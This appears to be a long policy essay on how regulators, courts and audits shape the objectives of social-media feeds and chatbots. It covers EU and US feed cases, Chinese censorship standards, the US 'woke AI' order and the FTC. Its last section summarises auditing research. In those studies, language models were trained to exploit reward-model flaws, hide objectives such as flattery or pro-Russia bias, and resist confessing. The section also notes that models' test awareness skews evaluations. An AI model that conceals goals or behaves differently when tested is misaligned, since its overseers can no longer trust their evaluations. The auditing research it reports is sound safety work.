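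The duty to explain doesn't require a platform to change its objective, and a list of parameters can reveal little about that objective. "We consider likes, reactions and comments" describes both the version of Facebook's score that puts the puppy first and the version that puts the immigration article first. A feed without profiling has a different objective, but only for users who choose it, and the default can stay the same. The feed without profiling could still rank posts by engagement, such as the number of comments they get from all users.

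The duty to reduce risks could apply to the default ranking, and the European Commission has begun to use it that way. The Act doesn't ban addictive design outright, as IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains, so the Commission has to show that a platform failed to deal with the risks. In February 2026, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*).

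In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. This time it said more clearly how it wanted the ranking to change, asking for recommendations "less focused on engagement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. This is about as close as a regulator has come to asking for a different objective, but it leaves a lot open. If Meta halved every engagement weight, every score would halve and the posts would stay in the same order. To comply in substance, Meta would have to reduce the weight on engagement relative to something else, such as users' survey answers, and the Commission would need to see both weights to check.

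Meta disagrees with the Commission's findings and points to its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day. The Commission considers such tools too easy to dismiss or too demanding for parents. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University had reported in June that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). Even if every tool worked, none would change how the feed ranks posts.

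The Commission published both sets of findings as preliminary, so neither company had to change its ranking at that point. If the Commission confirms its view of Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is more than $12 billion.

### American feed laws

At least 20 US states passed laws on children and social media in 2025, according to Geo News' *US jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* (2026). Many of these laws cover matters such as phones in schools or age checks, which don't change how feeds rank posts. However, California's SB 976, from 2024, restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year.

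These laws stop a platform from ranking posts by predictions of what will hold an individual child's attention, but they don't specify how to weight comments against likes. For a teenager without parental consent, this changes the feed more than any adjustment Facebook made to its weights. The laws don't change adults' feeds, and a feed of generally popular posts might still favor the immigration article over the puppy.

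In an industry group's challenge to California's restrictions, a court ruled that individual companies must take part if they want to contest how the restrictions apply to their own feeds. Meta then sued in its own name in November 2025 (Meta, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

### The addiction trials

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of thousands of similar suits to go to trial. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9. She blamed the platforms' design for her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026). The damages came to $6 million. A judge refused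 to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the judge had told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 bars claims about users' posts. This probably discourages plaintiffs from challenging ranking weights. Lawyers can easily discuss autoplay without mentioning any particular video, but the main effect of a ranking is to decide which videos a child sees. The verdict therefore gives companies a stronger reason to switch off autoplay than to change what they rank for.

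A second Los Angeles trial, involving two more teenagers, began in late October. Meta settled with both, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant at the end of the month, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta reportedly paid the two a total of $7 million. *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, by Morris, puts the number of pending cases against the four largest companies at about 9,800. Settling them all at the same average of $3.5 million would cost about $34 billion, though many may be weaker than the test cases. Such payments give a company a reason to change its product, but the reported terms don't require Meta to change its feeds.

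Meta's August settlement with nearly all the states does require changes. Four states had gone to trial on August 18, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years (some reports say $18 billion), subject to the court's approval. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists what Meta must do for users under 18:

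- limit use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction
- silence notifications at night and during school hours by default
- hide the number of likes and remove cosmetic surgery filters
- offer a feed that isn't personalised.

Only the last item concerns ranking, and it's optional. The announced terms don't include a target for what the feed promotes, whereas the housing settlement gave Meta numerical targets for its ad delivery. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomes the new protections but complains that they reach "the features of Meta’s platforms but not the engine". She calculates that $1.7 billion a year is roughly ten days of Meta's profit (Kopp 2026, *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*).

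She is right about the ranking, but the time limit does weaken the incentive behind it. If a girl already uses Instagram for two hours a day, a more gripping feed can't keep her on any longer unless her parents lift the limit. If she uses it for 40 minutes, a more gripping feed could still add up to 80 more. The limit protects the heaviest users, whom the lawsuits were mostly about, but Meta still has the same reason as before to turn light users into heavier ones.

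The optional feed could matter more than its place on the list suggests. EPIC, a privacy group, describes it as chronological, so it would have no engagement weights, and parents can make it their child's default. A critic quoted by Stocktonia wants Meta to make it the default for every teenager. Unless Meta does, most teenagers will probably keep the personalised feed because it's the default.

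## How governments press models on political content

The European Commission wants Meta to change its feeds for the sake of the people who use them, but governments also have their own interests in what AI systems produce, especially about politics. While voters benefit from a rule against false information about polling stations, a rule against harming the nation's image mainly serves its leaders, and a student who asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 learns less because of it. In Gabriel and Keeling's scheme, a model trained to protect the nation's image favours society, or at least its government, at the user's expense.

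China and the United States both set political requirements for chatbots. China requires tests before the public can use a model, while the US government mostly sets conditions on the models it buys.

### What China demands

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

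"Core socialist values" is too vague to train a model on, but China's current national standard turns the phrase into a list of risks with pass marks. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has applied since November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business were among the organisations that helped draft it.

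The list has 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values. These include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. The other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate medical information. A single score therefore combines political censorship with protections most users would welcome.

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
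|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand, and 10% of all data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
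| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that avoids every question about China would fail, so a company has to teach its model what it may say as well as when to refuse.

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filtering, so a developer whose model fails has to change the model. The standard also tells developers to use output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests using the question bank to improve the model and fine-tuning it on examples people have labelled for safety. If monitoring later reveals a problem, the developer should correct it through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

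If developers test a model on the same questions they used to improve it, the model may learn the test better than the behaviour. OpenAI's sycophancy score has the same weakness. Developers must update the question bank at least monthly, but this helps only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

A model can also meet the overall pass mark despite failing many political questions. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of subversion, separatism and national image. A model that failed all 150 would still score 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test is stricter. At least 60 of its 500 questions must cover those three risks, so a model that answered all 60 could refuse at most 88%, below the required 95%.

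It's unclear how strictly regulators apply the standard. Its detailed test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", and its translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the most demanding measures in such a competitive industry. But regulators do check political answers. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised teams from the Cyberspace Administration audited models and focused strongly on politically sensitive questions.

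### What Chinese models refuse, and why

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some models also gave answers that left out or misstated important facts. One said that China manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models in this test. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models. An invented answer can do more harm than a refusal, because the user may not realise that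 anything is missing.

These differences could come from the training data rather than from government requirements on developers. Chinese censors have removed so much from the internet that a model trained on Chinese text may never have seen some events discussed. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English, which should have removed much of the difference if gaps in Chinese text were the whole explanation. The models did refuse less often in English, but the change was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or poor quality can't fully explain their refusals.

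The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least often of the four models, which also suggests that regulation may have increased refusals. But ChatGLM came from an academic project, which could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

A chatbot's refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter around the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, looked for filters by recording the data that five chatbot services sent to a user's browser. They asked each service 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 queries five times. Filters blocked 186 of the queries at least once on Baidu's chatbot, 117 on Kimi, 88 on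 DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on Doubao.

Some filters consistently blocked questions before the model could answer. Four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Other filters checked the answer while the model was writing it. Asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning. In such cases, training clearly hadn't stopped the model from giving the information. These output filters were erratic. Of the 349 queries they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 all five times.

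Chinese companies seem to use both filters and training to control political content. Filters are useful because even a model that passes the national test can give unacceptable answers to one question in ten. They also affect fewer people than training does, because a developer abroad who downloads the model avoids the company's filters but keeps whatever the model learned in training.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government, for example from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. This fits earlier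 research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

Their comparison between countries was much less certain. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But there were only four models from each country, and randomly relabelling the models would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the difference. The comparison within each model is better evidence because each request serves as its own control. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate training from filters, but they also found the China effect among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that some of it comes from training.

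A government can also influence training without giving developers orders. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found signs of Chinese state media in the training of American models. Versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from that media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. State media is free and plentiful, so developers may collect it simply because they need Chinese text.

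### From Gemini's pictures to the "woke AI" order

The American dispute began with a developer's own choices. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini, when asked for historical pictures, produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era and Black and Asian versions of America's founders. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

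Google's original aim was reasonable, since an image generator that makes every doctor a white man is also inaccurate. The failure came from applying one objective to every request. Public ridicule made Google act quickly without a law, and it later did the same with OpenAI over GPT-4o.

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used the Gemini episode as an example. It bars federal agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including "diversity, equity, and inclusion", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). It sets two principles:

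- Truth-seeking means that a model should be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model should be nonpartisan, and that developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgements that users can see, so a developer can keep a political judgement in its model if it discloses it clearly. The principle is therefore partly a rule about openness.

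In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles. Every new contract for a language model must include them, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in a May 8 letter to its contracting staff. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

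Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results, and training that affects factual accuracy. It can ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would cover both China's and Colorado's. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

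The agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum doesn't set a bias score that a model must reach, so the two countries' systems work quite differently.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| What the government demands | Core socialist values, as part of a list of 31 risks | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
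| How it checks | Question banks with pass marks, and regulators' audits | Vendors' documents, and sometimes their own bias tests |
| What enters training | Screened data, safety examples and the question bank | Whatever the vendor chooses |
| What a company risks | Fines, or losing permission to operate | Losing the contract |

An American vendor could meet the conditions by giving agencies a version with a different system prompt, which would leave the model everyone else uses unchanged. A vendor that doesn't want to maintain two versions might instead retrain a single model for everyone, and the conditions would then affect the public too.

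### How the developers responded

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants and levels of emotion. Another model graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models. OpenAI didn't say which rewards or data produced the improvement.

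OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of how it handles political questions. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, 0.01% would still be 250,000 answers.

Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay defending each party's health policy, and a Claude model judged whether the model being tested responded to both equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, the figure Fortune reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

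Anthropic was more specific about training. It said it used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This made even-handedness part of the training objective. Neither company presented its work as a response to the July order, although both had a new commercial reason to publish good scores. Anthropic's test may also have influenced the government. A month after Anthropic published it, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of what agencies could ask about.

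xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly changed its chatbot's instructions. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July, after Musk had complained that Grok repeated left-leaning sources, xAI added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI removed that instruction, apologised, and blamed other outdated instructions that had made Grok imitate the tone of users' posts.

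Outsiders can date these changes exactly from the published prompts, which they can't do for most models. But the prompts don't show what xAI rewards in training. The pressure came mainly from the company's owner and users, not the government, so a rule that only limits what the state can demand would not have affected it.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Paired tests are a good argument for this view. An evaluator doesn't need to know which party is right about health care to notice that a model writes three careful paragraphs for one and a grudging sentence for the other. Liu and colleagues showed that a model helped with a petition in Atlanta and refused the same petition in Shanghai, which didn't require a theory of how many protests a chatbot should support. If a company can't explain a difference like that, a buyer can reasonably ask for a correction.

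Sceptics can reply that equal treatment is only right when both sides deserve it. Suppose a test pairs a request to argue that the 2020 US election was stolen with a request to argue that it wasn't. A model that writes two equally persuasive essays gets a perfect score for symmetry but may mislead readers of the false one. Adding a warning to that essay makes the model more truthful but less symmetrical, so the order's two principles can conflict. Somebody also has to decide which questions have two respectable sides, and the parties often disagree about that. A model that refuses both requests is symmetrical but unhelpful, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic also count refusals.

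The tests can still be useful, although the sceptics are right that no score can certify a model as neutral. A contract could require a model to give comparable help on a published list of disputed policies and to follow the evidence on a separate list of factual questions. People could then argue about the lists, which would be easier than arguing about "ideological dogmas". Under OMB's memorandum, agencies judge without such lists, so a cautious vendor has to guess what an official will find biased.

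### The free-speech question

The government generally can't punish a company for its political views, but it can choose what to buy. An agency can ask for a nonpartisan assistant for its staff, and the company can still sell a different one to other customers.

The condition becomes harder to defend if it affects what the company offers the public. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive AIDS funding, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A vendor could similarly argue that vague terms and the threat of termination push it to retrain its public model, and that an order against "woke AI" targets one side's views. The government could answer that a separate version of the model would satisfy the contract, and that the order's principles apply to partisan judgements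 of any kind. No court seems to have ruled on such a condition for language models.

### The claim that states make models lie

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed another order, this one directed at state AI laws. In it, he claimed that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results". He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law, according to PPC Land.

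The FTC published its answer, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1, more than three months late. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the objective they give it as accurately as it can. A company that secretly steers the system towards another objective may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary errors don't count as deception, and neither does blocking content such as child pornography. The statement would not create new legal obligations by itself. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

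A hypothetical hiring model illustrates the FTC's concern. An employer uses it to predict whether applicants will stay for two years, and it gives women an average chance of 60% and men 70%. Colorado's original law required companies to avoid outputs that might lead to such disparities, and National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* notes that the revised law can make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. A developer worried about liability might raise the women's average to 70%. If 60% was the best estimate, the employer would unknowingly get less accurate predictions.

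A law against discriminatory outcomes doesn't necessarily require a false output. The 60% figure may not have been the best estimate of anything the employer cares about. If women left because a manager who has since retired treated them badly, correcting the score would make it more accurate. The employer could also keep the predictions and change how it uses them, much as Meta's housing system leaves the predicted click rate alone and adjusts the bid.

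The FTC also weakens its own case for overriding state law by accepting that clear disclosure can prevent deception. If a developer can adjust its scores for Colorado and tell its customers, it can obey both governments. The disclosure would have to be prominent, because the FTC says a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026). Tech Policy Press argues that the FTC barely makes a case for overriding the states. EPIC (2026) says a company that ignores state consumer protections is more likely to be deceiving people than one that follows them.

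The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects on free-speech grounds. It argues that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that officials could use the vague statement to pressure developers informally. This objection is stronger than the one against the procurement rules because the FTC's policy would apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

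The FTC lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the reasons a company might steer its model, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Under the FTC's theory, a developer that quietly retrained its chatbot after a backlash could therefore also be accused of deception, even if its users had asked for the change.

The theory fits commercial objectives at least as well as ideological ones. Reed Smith quotes the FTC's concern about companies that steer systems "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". Someone who asks a chatbot whether her cover letter is ready expects an honest opinion. If the developer had secretly trained the chatbot to say whatever would bring her back, the developer would be steering the answer towards an objective she hadn't chosen.

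## What audits can and cannot verify about an objective

To win a case like that, the FTC would have to prove what the developer had trained the chatbot to do. The chatbot's answers wouldn't be enough, because different kinds of training can produce the same answer. A chatbot may praise a weak cover letter because it was rewarded for return visits or thumbs-ups, or because it learned from example answers by overly polite writers. Someone outside the team that built it would have to audit the training itself, and how much they could find out would depend mostly on what the company let them see.

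### Four levels of access

| What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the model behaves on the prompts she tries, and whether versions differ | Why it behaves that way |
| Internal documents and interviews | What the company meant to reward, who decided, and what they knew | Whether engineers trained the model that way |
| Reward signals and training data | Which answers earned higher scores | What the model learned from those scores |
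| Presence during training | Whether the company used the objective it described, and how it reacted to bad results | Whatever she didn't look at, and what happens after she leaves |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked mainly with outputs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had API access to the model and received its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Raw reasoning can help auditors investigate a model's objective because it sometimes includes the model's guesses about what a grader wants. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the tested settings. OpenAI has also acknowledged that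 models' awareness of being tested has influenced some evaluation results.

Documents can reveal a developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning, but they can't easily find facts the company left out. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR also received a draft critique by the company's stress-testing team, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The critique was probably the most useful, because Anthropic's staff had written it for colleagues rather than for METR.

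An auditor who has the reward signals can test the objective directly. Suppose she prepares 1,000 pairs of answers to people who want feedback on their writing. The two answers in each pair are identical except that one flatters the writer. She runs the company's reward code on all of them, and the flattering answer scores higher in 700 pairs. She knows then that the company rewards flattery on such requests, whatever it has written in its behaviour specification. She needs every signal and its weight for this test, because one signal can favour flattery even when the weighted total doesn't.

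The auditor still wouldn't know what the model had learned from those rewards, as Meta's goodbyes showed. She would also need to check that the files the company gave her were the ones it used. She could take a copy of the model saved partway through training, continue training it with those files, and see whether it changes as the original did.

An auditor who is present during training can also learn about decisions that leave little trace, such as a manager choosing a model that users return to more often over one that is more candid. But she may have far more material than she can read. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered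 significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model conceals. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models liked.

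Four teams who didn't know about this aim then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts through an API, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts intended to make the model reveal the aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise.

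This is the best direct evidence that deeper access helps auditors find an objective, but it comes from one model and four teams. The training data was also unusually revealing, because it included documents that explicitly described the flaws. A commercial developer's data would contain ratings and comparisons instead of such descriptions, and an auditor would have to work out the pattern from those.

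Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, followed this up with many more models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

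The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. The team counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
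| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs, though an auditor can't use them through an ordinary chat window. Tools that use the model's internal activity helped with some models and hurt with others. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, so the auditing agent pursued false leads.

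The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers usually train chatbots with example answers and rewards, so the lower figure may be the better guide to a commercial model that hides something. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

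With ordinary chat alone, the auditing agent reliably detected constant flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond. It detected deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 of 64 when it also had Petri's summaries. An auditor with no special access can therefore catch a chatbot that praises everything, but may miss one that gives in when the user pushes back.

None of the agents had the training data or the rewards, so AuditBench doesn't measure how much those would have helped. Still, its results and those of the earlier experiment together suggest that a regulator who can demand only one thing beyond a model's outputs should ask for the training records rather than the weights.

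### How an audit changes training

Like a launch test, an audit changes a training objective only if the developer retrains the system in response to a failure. Once a company has to pass the audit, the audited measure becomes a training target, as low sycophancy did when OpenAI began scoring models for it. Whether that helps users depends on how closely the measure corresponds to the harm it is meant to capture.

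Suppose an auditor tests chatbots on requests for opinions about cover letters and fails any chatbot that responds with flattery to more than 10% of them. One chatbot flatters in 30% of its responses, so its developer trains it on similar letters until the rate drops to 5%. The auditor then tries a second set of requests that the developer has never seen, about business plans and quarrels as well as letters. The old version flatters in 30% of its responses to this set, and the new one in 22%. The rate fell by 25 points on the first set and by 8 on the second, so only about a third of the improvement carried over. An auditor who used only the first set would greatly overestimate how much the retraining reduced flattery.

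Keeping some questions secret is more useful than writing a longer public test, as long as the auditor changes them before the developer can learn them. An auditor with access to the training data can also search it for her questions. A badly chosen measure is harder to fix. Meta's housing targets count ad impressions rather than the people who see the ads, and keeping test questions secret would not change that.

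Auditors can also check the tests themselves. OpenAI has engaged Transluce, a nonprofit, to examine the quality and coverage of its alignment evaluations. If those evaluations miss a problem, training a model to pass them will leave that problem in place.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies almost entirely on audits. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

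The auditor uses the tool's outputs to calculate the share of each sex and racial group that it selects, then divides each share by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor doesn't have to find out what the vendor trained the tool to predict, or whether it picks people who do the job well.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. A low ratio might still bring bad publicity or a discrimination suit, and the employer might then press the vendor to retrain the tool. But this pressure works only if employers publish their ratios.

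For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, or 4.6%, and 13 notices to candidates. The paper has that title because a missing report doesn't prove a breach. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

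The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. This was partly because the department relied on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to file if they never learn that a tool rejected them.

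### What European regulators can demand

Of the laws covered here, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a description of the objective. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the training process, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but for models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. They don't have to publish the documentation, but regulators can request it. Models released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

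A developer could try to comply by listing goals such as "helpfulness, accuracy and safety" without their weights, just as a platform could publish a feed's ranking factors without theirs. The Act also mentions "the relevance of the different parameters". The European Commission could read this as covering reward weights, though a developer might argue that it means something else.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand further information and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the information isn't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission could therefore ask for the reward configuration and run the test with 1,000 pairs. But finding that a chatbot rewards flattery wouldn't by itself prove a breach,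 because the Act requires developers to document their objective, not to choose a particular one.

A platform audited under the Digital Services Act pays for the yearly audit and must give auditors the relevant data, access to its premises and answers to their questions. An auditor checking whether Instagram has properly assessed the risks of its feed can therefore ask for the ranking weights. If her opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month after receiving her recommendations to say how it will follow them or explain why it won't. But she has to decide what counts as adequate, because the law doesn't limit how much weight the ranking can give to engagement.

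### State laws on auditors and audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Repeated audits can reveal changes that a single audit would miss, such as rewards giving more weight to approval than they did the year before, but only if the auditors examine the rewards. If they only check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, and the plan doesn't cover rewards, the developer can pass without showing them to the auditors.

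California's auditor registry can help a buyer find out who an auditor is and whom the auditor has worked for. It doesn't by itself give the auditor access to a developer's training records, and it doesn't affect who pays the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The companies and the evaluators then had to settle what these pledges meant.

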